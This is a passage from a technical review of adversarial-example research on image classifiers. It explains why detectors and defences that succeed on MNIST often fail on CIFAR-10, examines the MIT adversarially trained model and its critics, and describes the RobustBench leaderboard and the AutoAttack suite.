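The retrained classifier comes from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). The developer trains an ordinary classifier, makes an attacked copy of every training image, gives all the copies an eleventh label, and trains a new classifier on the originals and copies together. On MNIST, the new classifier gave the eleventh label to 98.5% of the attacked test digits and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1 in 100 attacks succeeded.

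Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, kept the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to separate clean images from attacked ones. They reported accuracy of about 99% or more on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Carlini and Wagner are wrong to write that neither method claimed to work on CIFAR-10. But Gong and colleagues used weaker attacks than Carlini and Wagner did. Their detector worked on photographs against a weak attack and on digits against a strong one, and failed only when Carlini and Wagner tested it on photographs with a strong attack.

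Gong and colleagues had themselves found that their detector also missed attacks weaker than those it was trained on. After training on CIFAR-10 attacks with ε = 0.03, it caught 99.97% of new attacks of that size but only 0.3% of attacks with ε = 0.01. They saw similar results on MNIST and SVHN, so testing on digits alone would have revealed this problem.

### The black border of MNIST

The clearest example of a result that depended on the dataset is a detector from *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 784 pixel values of a digit with 784 coefficients, each measuring how much of a certain pattern the image contains. PCA derives these patterns from the training images and ranks them by how much those images vary in each one. The first patterns capture broad differences in shape, while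 the coefficients of the last patterns hardly change from one digit to the next.

The detector processes an image x in three steps:

1. It computes the coefficients, Uᵀx, where each column of U is one pattern.
2. It divides each coefficient by its usual spread among the training images. In symbols this gives Σ^(−½)Uᵀx, where Σ holds the variance of each coefficient.
3. It takes the rescaled coefficients from the 700th onwards and computes their variance. A high value means that the image is probably attacked.

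On MNIST, this variance perfectly separated clean digits from attacked ones. Every digit attacked with FGSM had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect and then looked for its cause. The makers of MNIST had centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly 0. Pixels that never vary end up in the last patterns, and the last 74 of the 784 patterns together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. An attack that makes small changes all over the image gives some border pixels a value slightly above 0. The second step then divides the resulting coefficients by their usual spread, which is close to 0. If that spread is 10⁻¹⁵, for example, a change of 0.01 becomes 10 trillion.

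The detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black. That check doesn't require PCA, and it doesn't help detect attacks on images without a black border, such as CIFAR-10 photographs, which fill their frames. When Carlini and Wagner repeated their analysis on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images and concluded that the detector was specific to MNIST.

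Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested their detector on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as well as on MNIST. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. On both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the detector scored 100% against FGSM and between 92% and 93% against an attack that takes many small steps.

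The difference in attacks probably explains most of the disagreement, since Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works and so leaves less to detect. They also compared the average size of each coefficient rather than the variance of the rescaled coefficients, so their CIFAR-10 result isn't an exact repeat of the original test. Even so, adding two photographic datasets had not revealed that the near-perfect MNIST result came from the border, which Carlini and Wagner discovered by asking why the number was so large.

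The same idea needs a different calculation for full-size photographs. Ordinary PCA uses a table of how every pixel value varies with every other, which has about 615,000 entries for MNIST but would have about 22.7 billion for colour images of 224×224 pixels. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) instead analyses the rows of each ImageNet picture separately, which gives only 224 components. It cites Carlini and Wagner as having shown that PCA is an effective defence against certain attacks on smaller datasets. It omits their finding that the effect came from the MNIST border and disappeared on CIFAR-10, which is also a small dataset.

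### When attacked photographs look more typical than the originals

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two detectors that don't depend on raw pixels. The first assumes that an attack moves an image away from the region where natural images lie. It takes the activity φ(x) in the network's last hidden layer, which serves as a summary of the image's content, and compares it with the activity for training images of the class t that the network has just predicted:

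density(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images s in X_t, the set with label t, and σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. A training image at distance σ adds e⁻¹, or 0.37, to the sum, while one at 3σ adds about 0.0001. An image with a low density resembles few training images of its supposed class, and the detector rejects it.

Feinman and colleagues illustrated this with a few MNIST digits. As the attack progressed, each digit's density fell for the correct label and rose for the wrong one. The researchers expected attacked images to move towards the wrong class without reaching it, leaving a gap that the detector could find.

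This method worked on MNIST even against Carlini and Wagner's attack. But on CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so a rule that rejects unusual images would tend to reject the original before the attacked copy. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method works on digits because it is essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its resemblance to known examples. Earlier research had found a similar method effective at defending MNIST. Their explanation seems plausible, since two handwritten 7s have far more in common than two photographs of birds.

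Feinman and colleagues had foreseen that density would fail if an attacked image came very close to the wrong class, and designed their second detector for such cases. It uses dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network, but after training instead of during it. The detector runs the same image through the network T times, with different parts off each time, and measures how much the outputs disagree:

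U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

Here ŷᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, and ȳ is the average of these lists. If every run returns "7" with certainty, both terms equal 1 and U is 0. If half the runs return "7" and half return "9", the first term is still 1 but the second is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so U is 0.5. The detector flags images with a high U.

This detector caught 75% of attacked digits and 95% of attacked photographs, a result Carlini and Wagner call surprising. This may be because an attack needs to change a CIFAR-10 picture much less than a digit (an average L2 distance of 0.17 against 2.05). The attacked photograph may then be only just inside the wrong class, where small disturbances in the network change its answer. Without false-alarm rates for both datasets, we can't be sure how large the difference is.

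The ranking of the detectors also changed between the two datasets. The dropout detector did much worse than the retrained classifier on MNIST but much better on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the most effective of the ten. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, objects that the method works only on networks with dropout, and that newer designs get better results from a different technique.

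### Whether the dataset caused the difference

When Carlini and Wagner moved from MNIST to CIFAR-10, they also switched from a small convolutional network to a deeper one, a ResNet. The switch was reasonable because a network suited to digits would classify photographs poorly, but some of the differences in results may come from the networks rather than the images. This doesn't affect the border explanation, which depends only on the pixels. The density and dropout results are less certain because both detectors use the network's internal activity or its outputs.

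Later comparisons have the same problem. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that tests detectors on four datasets, uses a different classifier for each, with six layers for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. The review also describes CIFAR-10 as "not a complex task", although four years earlier Carlini and Wagner had called it substantially more difficult than MNIST.

Other researchers have found that attacks on digits are usually easier to detect. The detector in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) caught every attacked MNIST digit for ε of 0.01 or more but missed some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, with false alarms at about 10% on both datasets. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations* (2020) reports worst-case attack success rates up to 45% lower on MNIST and 27% lower on CIFAR-10 than with existing detectors. The dropout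 result shows that digits aren't always the easier case.

### The rules that followed

Carlini and Wagner's closing advice to anyone proposing a defence included testing it on more than MNIST. They had found that defences tested only on MNIST typically didn't allow an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, couldn't detect even FGSM there, or were weaker than the other defences in the study. They considered CIFAR-10 hard enough for the time being but thought researchers might later need ImageNet.

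Carlini and Wagner also asked researchers to release their code. The inventors of seven of the ten detectors had not done so, even on request, so the pair had to rebuild those detectors from the published descriptions. The experiments were not easy to repeat, even though everyone could download the same digits and photographs.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. If a defence's inventors had claimed security on MNIST and on another dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one. They tested six defences on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. This rule saves work and tests each defence on its most demanding claim, but they acknowledge that it makes the defences hard to compare. The highest accuracy under attack was 55%, for the defence tested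 on MNIST, whose inventors had not claimed that it worked on CIFAR-10. That result doesn't show that it is better than the best defence on CIFAR-10, a form of adversarial training that reached 47%.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues counted any wrong label as a successful attack. On ImageNet, they required a particular wrong label, chosen at random, because many of its labels are closely related and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter. They tested on only 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with all 10,000 test images in each of the smaller datasets. Ten clearly distinct classes make an attack's success easier to define, and this advantage of toy data applies to classifiers as well as to generative models.

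*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a long checklist for testing defences. Its advice on datasets concerns how much distortion each can take, and it doesn't repeat the rule about using more than MNIST. With noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, people can often still read an MNIST digit, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. At 0.5 the dataset no longer matters, because an attacker can move every pixel to the middle of the range and turn any image into the same solid grey. If a defence appears to beat random guessing at that limit, the attack used to test it must have been faulty. Researchers can use these limits to catch mistakes quickly, but only if they know the limit for their dataset.

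In the checklist, Carlini and colleagues also regret how other researchers used Carlini and Wagner's study. It tested detectors against attackers unaware of the detector only to show that some failed even then, but other researchers cited it as a reason to test only against such attackers. Carlini and colleagues call resisting an unaware attacker a bare minimum. By that standard, 70% detection with 40% false alarms is strong evidence that a detector fails, but the 95% for dropout on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that it is secure.

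### Why failure counts for more than success

The rules depend on an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe. A researcher can show that a defence is broken with one working attack, but a defender has to show that no attack can work. Carlini and colleagues reason similarly about the perturbation budget. A system that can't resist small pixel changes almost certainly won't resist a real attacker, but one that can may still fail, because a real attacker has other options.

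There are good reasons to treat success on MNIST as only weak evidence for a defence. The PCA detector had a perfect score on digits for a reason that has no equivalent in photographs, and testing it on more digits would only have confirmed that score. It is less clear that failure on MNIST is strong evidence against a defence.

The second half also assumes that digits are easier to defend than photographs. Failure on MNIST disproves a claim about MNIST, but it counts against a defence for photographs only if methods that fail on the easy data also fail on the hard data, and the dropout detector shows that some don't. A researcher who kept only detectors that caught 90% of attacks on MNIST would have discarded the dropout detector and kept the retrained classifier, which was nearly useless on CIFAR-10. In a related case, from the study by Mahmood and colleagues, the ImageNet defence did badly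 on the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner relied on this assumption themselves. The detector based on principal components of the inner layers had originally been tested on ImageNet, where its first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner showed that it failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and added that others had found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack. But attacks on an easily fooled classifier are not necessarily hard to detect. CIFAR-10 pictures took smaller changes to attack than digits did, yet the dropout detector caught more of the CIFAR-10 attacks. The principal-component detector's failure on two small datasets, against a stronger attack than the original one, is a good reason to distrust its ImageNet result, but only a test on ImageNet could have shown whether it fails there too.

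For attacks, unlike defenses, success on digits should be stronger evidence than failure. If digits are usually easier to defend, an attack that succeeds on them has passed the harder test, and one that fails on them may still work on photographs. Failure is also weak evidence because, as Carlini and colleagues note, attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them. A single success on MNIST, however, proves that a particular digit classifier is vulnerable.

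An attack that succeeds on one dataset may not work on others. For example, the output attack that Kos and colleagues tried on image-generating models usually worked on MNIST but almost never on SVHN. Researchers who claim that an attack threatens real systems therefore have to test it on harder data too. To show only that a defence is broken, they can test the attack on just the dataset for which the defence's inventors made their claim.

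## Whether robustness on MNIST is a solved problem

In tests by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, one form of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It did so much better on MNIST that many researchers came to regard attacks on digits as a nearly solved problem. Whether they were right depends on which changes an attacker may make and on who decides which digit an altered image shows.

### The model that held up

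The method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who express attack and defence in one formula:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, and L is its error on the altered image x + δ, whose correct label is y. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the error most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case error low on average. If the developer got this average close to zero, no attack within the budget could succeed, even one that nobody has invented yet.

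Computing the inner maximum exactly is too hard for a network of useful size, so the researchers approximated it with PGD, the attack that takes many small steps. To check the approximation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each sample image. The runs ended at different altered images but at very similar levels of error. The researchers conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better, but this doesn't cover attackers who don't use gradients.

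"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" set ε at 0.3 for MNIST, so the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4% against FGSM. After adversarial training with PGD, the same kind of network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.03, and the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against the strongest attack. The digit network was right about twice as often under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel almost ten times as much. Below, "the MIT model" means the adversarially trained MNIST network, after the university where the paper's research group worked.

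The same researchers then invited others to attack their model. In *MNIST Challenge* (2017), they published the training code but kept the parameters secret, along with a digital fingerprint of the file so that entrants could later check that nobody had swapped the model. Entrants altered all 10,000 test digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, and the organisers ran the model on the results. The best of these black-box attacks reduced accuracy to 92.76%. The organisers released the parameters in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard, for white-box attacks, the next month. It began with their own best attack, which reduced accuracy to 89.62%. The top entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, and the contest closed in May 2022.

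In almost four years, outside attackers who knew everything about the model fooled it on only 162 more of the 10,000 digits than its inventors had. Few defences have such good evidence behind them, although the contest accepted only one kind of change to the images. The small dataset made the evidence easier to gather, because a complete entry was one modest file that the organisers could score immediately.

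### What black and white pixels explain

A much simpler defence does nearly as well on digits, according to Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. In an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A program can therefore round every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image and lose very little of the digit. With rounding at 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, the attacker has these options:

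| Original pixel | Values the attacker can reach | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | 0 to 0.3 | always 0 |
| White, 1 | 0.7 to 1 | always 1 |
| Mid-grey, 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.75 | 0 or 1 |

A change of 0.1 takes the mid-grey pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 and flips it. But black and white pixels never flip, so on average the attacker can affect at most 6% of the image, or about 47 of the 784 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary network without adversarial training. A white-box attack with many steps produced an error rate of at most 11.4%, close to the MIT model's result.

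Goel's thresholding defence, from the first section, uses the same trick with a threshold of 0.3. Moving the threshold to 0.5 delays the failure until ε reaches 0.5.

The MIT model had learned a version of this trick by itself. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β), which is 0 for every pixel x below a threshold and rises steadily above it, so it removes small changes to black pixels. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test digit. Rounding may succeed where their version failed because it also removes changes to bright pixels, which a ReLU filter passes on.

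The shortcut shows how a defence can work on MNIST, but it doesn't prove that pixel values are why CIFAR-10 is harder. The two datasets also differ in content and colour, and researchers use different networks for them. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues changed the pixel values while keeping the content of the images. They blurred MNIST to different degrees, which adds greys, and saturated CIFAR-10, which pushes its pixel values towards the extremes. They trained a new network on each version and tested it on that version.

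Blurring MNIST digits barely changed the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 dropped significantly as the digits became smoother. When every pixel was either pure black or pure white, the adversarially trained network did almost as well under attack as on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, increasing the images' saturation raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the same networks' accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Reducing saturation below the original level lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. People could still recognise the objects in all these versions.

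Grosse wanted small datasets for this kind of controlled experiment. It is strong evidence that nearly black-and-white pixels account for much of MNIST's apparent robustness. They may not account for all of it, because the attacks on the saturated photographs had a budget of only 8/255, about a tenth of the budget for digits. Ding and colleagues also found that robust accuracy varied widely when they changed only the exposure of the CIFAR-10 photographs, as a camera might. A robustness score therefore depends partly on lighting, even within one dataset.

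### Four objections to the MIT model

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) raises four objections, one of which is rounding. The other three are that the MIT model resists only the kind of change it was trained on, that it labels meaningless noise as a digit with high confidence, and that the smallest changes that fool it make little sense to people.

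Whether a model counts as robust on MNIST depends on how researchers measure the size of a change. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an L∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels by up to 0.3 each, but not turn any black pixel white. An L2 budget of 1.5 lets the attacker turn two black pixels white, which has an L2 size of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, but not change every pixel by 0.3, which has an L2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A third measure, L0, counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each one changes. Changes limited by any of the three measures can leave a digit readable, so there is no reason to accept a model's mistakes under one measure and not another.

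Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks on each model and kept the most successful result for every digit. The table gives the percentage of digits that each model still classified correctly. The number in brackets is the median size of the change needed to fool the model, so larger is better.

| Model | L∞ up to 0.3 | L2 up to 1.5 | L0 up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
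| Ordinary network with rounding | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| MIT model | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| ABS with rounding | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Changing four pixels was enough to fool the MIT model on half the digits, compared with nine for an undefended network. The median L2 distance needed to fool it was only a little larger than for the undefended network. The model did resist L∞ changes, but this had not made it more robust in general.

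Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST model with PGD, a gradient-based attack, and reported good accuracy even for L2 changes of 4.5, which they considered large enough to confuse a person. Schott and colleagues tested the same model with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the model returns, not its gradients, and found that the median L2 change needed to fool it was 1.4. They note that without this attack, the model would have looked much more robust than it is.

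Their objection about rounding is only partly convincing. The network with rounding and the MIT model tie at a median distance of 0.34, but at the budget of 0.3 the MIT model kept 88% accuracy and the network with rounding kept 64%. Tramèr and colleagues had measured 88.6% or more for rounding, but they used a different network and attacked it in fewer ways than Schott and colleagues did. Rounding achieves a large part of what adversarial training does on MNIST, but the stronger tests suggest that adversarial training adds something.

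The same columns show how much a fixed budget can distort a ranking. The MIT model's accuracy fell from 88% at a budget of 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, a drop that a leaderboard with a budget of 0.3 would not show. Schott and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured ABS with rounding, and Mądry and colleagues had themselves plotted a sharp drop just past the budget they trained with.

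### A classifier that draws each digit

The alternative, called analysis by synthesis (ABS), uses ten variational autoencoders, the compress-and-rebuild models from the second section. Each one learns from a single digit, so one can draw only 0s, another only 1s, and so on. To classify an image x, ABS asks each of the ten to draw the digit as close to x as it can, and picks the one that does best. For digit y, the score is

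ℓ_y(x) = max_z { −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − D_KL } + C

G_y(z) is the image that decoder y generates from the latent code z. The first term falls as that image gets further from x, and D_KL penalises unusual codes. σ and C are constants. An autoencoder's encoder would normally supply the code, but an attacker can fool an encoder, so ABS doesn't use its encoder for classification. Instead, it tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one in 50 small steps.

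This design limits what a small change can do. Leaving aside the penalty for unusual codes, suppose the best drawing of a 7 is at an L2 distance of 3 from the image and the best drawing of a 1 is at a distance of 5. A change of size 0.5 can alter each distance by at most 0.5, so the 7 is still closer. The attacker needs a change of at least 1 to bring both distances to 4. Schott and colleagues used this reasoning to compute, for each digit, an L2 distance within which no attack can succeed, which averaged 0.69. The calculation assumes that the search finds the best code, which they consider nearly true in practice.

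ABS also addresses the objection about noise. It adds a constant to every digit's score before converting the scores to probabilities, so an image that resembles no digit gets roughly equal probabilities for all ten. The MIT model and an ordinary network both classified patterns that nobody would recognise as a number as digits, with over 90% confidence.

Schott and colleagues would call MNIST solved only if a model had at least 99% accuracy on clean digits and made mistakes that make sense to people. An altered image should start to look as if it could belong to either class before the model changes its answer. They print the smallest changes that fooled each model, so readers can judge this for themselves. The changes are almost invisible for an ordinary network. For the MIT model, they are easy to see but don't resemble any other digit. For ABS, many of the altered images look like a cross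 between two digits.

ABS comes closest to their definition, but it has serious weaknesses. It kept only 8% accuracy under the L∞ budget on which the MIT model did best, and the version with rounding lost most of the gain under L2. Its structure also prevents attackers from computing gradients directly, which the researchers admit may give it an unfair advantage. They designed an attack for it and released the model for others to try. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy before any attack. The method relies on generating convincing images of each class, so it suits handwritten digits much better than photographs.

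### When a digit changes and the answer doesn't

So far the attacker has kept the digit the same and tried to change the model's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, did the reverse. They changed what the digit shows and looked for models that kept their old answer. If O(x) is the label a person gives and G(x) the label the model gives, such an image x* satisfies

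G(x*) = G(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x)

Rounding each pixel to black or white makes it easy to change the digit a person sees without changing the program's answer. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can add strokes of brightness 0.3 to a black background. A person sees dark grey lines that may turn a 1 into a 4, but the program rounds them to black and classifies the original 1.

To make such images for any model, Jacobsen and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit with a different label, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, and some stretching. They then changed each pixel's value in the test digit by up to 0.3 towards its value in the other digit. For an L0 version, they grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and copied only the clusters needed to change which digit the image showed, about 26 pixels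 on average. Either version took several minutes per image. The procedure relies on comparing images pixel by pixel, which works for centred digits but would be a poor measure of similarity between photographs.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. All of them agreed with the official label on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. This agreement is an advantage of MNIST, because disagreement about an altered digit must then come from the alteration. The L0 version changed people's answer for 55% of the digits and the L∞ version for 21%. If at least 70% of viewers must agree on the new label, the figures are 48% and 14%.

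ABS and a model trained with the MIT group's form of adversarial training both gave the old label to all 21 digits that the L∞ version had changed. The usual scoring counts each of these answers as a success.

A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on those 21 digits, and the usual scoring would count each change as an error. Its robust accuracy on this sample could not exceed 79%, below the MIT model's 88% on the full test set. The stricter count raises the limit to 86%, but 100 digits are too few to distinguish that from 88%. Under either count, a model may gain the last few points of robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 by ignoring changes that people notice.

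Jacobsen and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that training for robustness makes a model more prone to this failure. An undefended network also gave the old label to all 21 of the L∞ digits, so these cannot show that the defences made the failure more likely. On the 55 successful L0 digits, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time. A defence built to resist L0 changes agreed only 38% of the time, which fits the argument, but ABS agreed 58% of the time despite being much harder to fool by changing a few pixels.

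*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a follow-up by Florian Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and three others, extended the attack to models with mathematically proven robustness. Human labellers again saw a different digit in images that lay within the proven limit. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed that the model would keep its original label, which was now wrong.

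A smaller perturbation budget would reduce the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues advise researchers to choose the budget more carefully and warn that one value may not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

### Defending against several changes at once

Real changes to an image don't stay within a fixed limit per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues rotated digits by 20 degrees before applying an L∞ attack. The rotation alone caused less than 5% errors, but adding the attack reduced the accuracy of both the MIT model and their network with rounding to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels, the accuracy of both models dropped below 50%.

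Digits can also be damaged without an attacker. For *MNIST-C* (2019), Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer applied 15 kinds of corruption to the MNIST test digits, including blur, fog and stray lines. They found that several published defences against attacks made networks less accurate on the corrupted digits. An attacker searches for the worst change to each image, whereas these corruptions are the same for every model, so they can expose a defence's weakness without such a search.

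The obvious remedy is to train on all the kinds of change at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. In their main test, the attacker can choose the most effective kind of change for each image.

Training on both L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts mostly worked on MNIST. A model trained only on noise kept 91.4% accuracy against noise but only 0.2% when the attacker could rotate the digit instead. Training on both raised accuracy against rotation to 83.8%. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine a partial rotation with partial noise, a combination the model had not seen in training.

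A model trained against L∞, L1 (the sum of the changes to all pixels) and L2 changes together kept only about half its accuracy, although separate models can resist each kind of change well. Tramèr and Boneh traced much of the failure to the thresholds that the MIT group had found inside its own model. A filter that ignores every pixel darker than 0.3 is a sound defence against an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3, who can't raise a black pixel past the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can get past the filter by raising a few pixels to 0.8. But PGD misses this attack because it chooses each step by measuring the effect of a tiny change, and raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.01 has no effect.

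During training, such an attack produces images that don't fool the model, and the model learns to deprive the attack of useful gradients rather than to resist the change. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attack that needs no gradients still succeeds, which also explains why the Boundary Attack had found weaknesses in the MIT model that PGD missed.

Part of the difficulty may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for an artificial task, in which a classifier predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from two kinds of features. One feature, x₀, usually equals y. Each of the other d features equals y times a small number η, plus random noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of these weak features averages 300 when y is +1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign almost always matches y.

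An L∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can change the sum's average from 300 to −300, but hardly affects x₀. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but can change the sum by at most 2. The L1 attacker therefore defeats a model that relies on x₀, and the L∞ attacker defeats one that relies on the sum. By the theorem, no classifier can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks. Images are far more complicated than this, so although the proof shows that such a conflict can exist, it doesn't establish how large the conflict is for digits.

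### Whether to keep using MNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues write that MNIST is "typically a poor choice" for studying adversarial examples and especially defences, because its pixels are nearly binary and its classes are well separated. In the same year, Tramèr and Boneh wrote that MNIST "should not be abandoned as a benchmark just yet". Florian Tramèr coauthored both papers, and the two statements are compatible because the first is a warning against using MNIST to show that a defence works, while both papers use it to show that defences fail. Jacobsen and colleagues chose MNIST for that purpose because they reasoned that if defences based on a distance limit work well anywhere, they should work there.

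That reasoning assumes that digits are the easier case, which the dropout detector in the previous section had already put in doubt. The results for several kinds of change are another reason for caution. Tramèr and Boneh argue that failing on such a simple dataset raises questions about extending current defences to harder tasks. But their explanation for the failure depends on MNIST's black background, which encourages a network to use thresholds. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against both L∞ and L1 changes kept 61.1% accuracy, about 5 points below the best that separate models would allow. The comparison with MNIST isn't exact, because the attacker there could choose from three kinds of change instead of two. Still, resisting several attacks moderately reduced accuracy on both datasets, while the collapse caused by masked gradients appeared only on MNIST.

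MNIST therefore remains useful for finding out why a defence fails. The networks trained on it are small enough that the MIT group could see what individual filters were doing, and its digits are clear enough that forty people could judge what an altered image showed. The figure of 88% at ε = 0.3 is still a sound measurement of one narrow ability, but it is a poor reason to trust a classifier with anything else, including digits tilted by 20 degrees.

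## The public leaderboard for robustness on CIFAR-10

The MIT group's contest tested one model thoroughly, but it couldn't show how that model compared with others. By 2021 more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared. Researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks themselves and ran them on their own model. If one paper reported 52% robust accuracy and another 47%, a reader couldn't tell whether the first defence was better or its inventors had attacked it less effectively.

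*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) presents a public leaderboard, first put online in 2020, to make such figures comparable. Earlier attempts had shortcomings. Two competitions at a leading conference captured the best defences only up to their deadlines. The website RobustML relied on outsiders to attack the listed defences, and too few did. The platform DEEPSEC averaged results over many attacks, although a real attacker would use the one that works best.

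### One dataset, one budget, four attacks

The largest of RobustBench's rankings uses CIFAR-10 with the MIT group's L∞ limit of 8/255. Croce and colleagues kept this established limit because they assumed that changes this small never alter what a picture shows.

The attacks come from a fixed suite called AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence:

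1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the network's ordinary training error;
2. the same method with a different objective, explained below;
3. an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label;
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies 9,300 of 10,000 unattacked images correctly. If the first attack makes the model misclassify 2,000 of them, the second another 150, the third 5 and the fourth none, 7,145 remain and the robust accuracy is 71.45%.

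The second attack guards against a simple way of defeating the first. A classifier computes a raw score z for every label and picks the highest. In its basic form, the second attack tries to push this ratio below zero:

(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here y is the correct label, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. If the top three scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct label has the 5, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the network's answers and the ratio stay the same. But the ordinary training error becomes so small that the computer rounds it and its gradient to zero, which leaves the first attack with no direction to follow.

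AutoAttack has no settings to tune by hand, so nobody can make a model look robust by choosing a poor step size. It is also practical to run on small images. In 2021, testing one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

A fixed suite of attacks can't test every kind of defence fairly, so the leaderboard has three entry rules. A classifier must have usable gradients, which excludes defences that round every pixel to black or white. It must always give the same answer for the same image, which excludes defences that distort images at random. It must not run a search while classifying, which would exclude ABS, a defence that does well on MNIST by searching for the best drawing of each digit. Croce and colleagues argue that most defences of these kinds only make gradient-based attacks harder, but they concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard.

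Entrants must also describe their method in a public paper and hand over the trained parameters. The organisers then run AutoAttack on the model. They can temporarily list a model without its parameters, but they mark the result as unverified. They publish the parameters if the model's creators agree, and by 2021 anyone could load more than 80 of these models with two lines of code. This saves later researchers from having to rebuild models, which Carlini and Wagner had to do.

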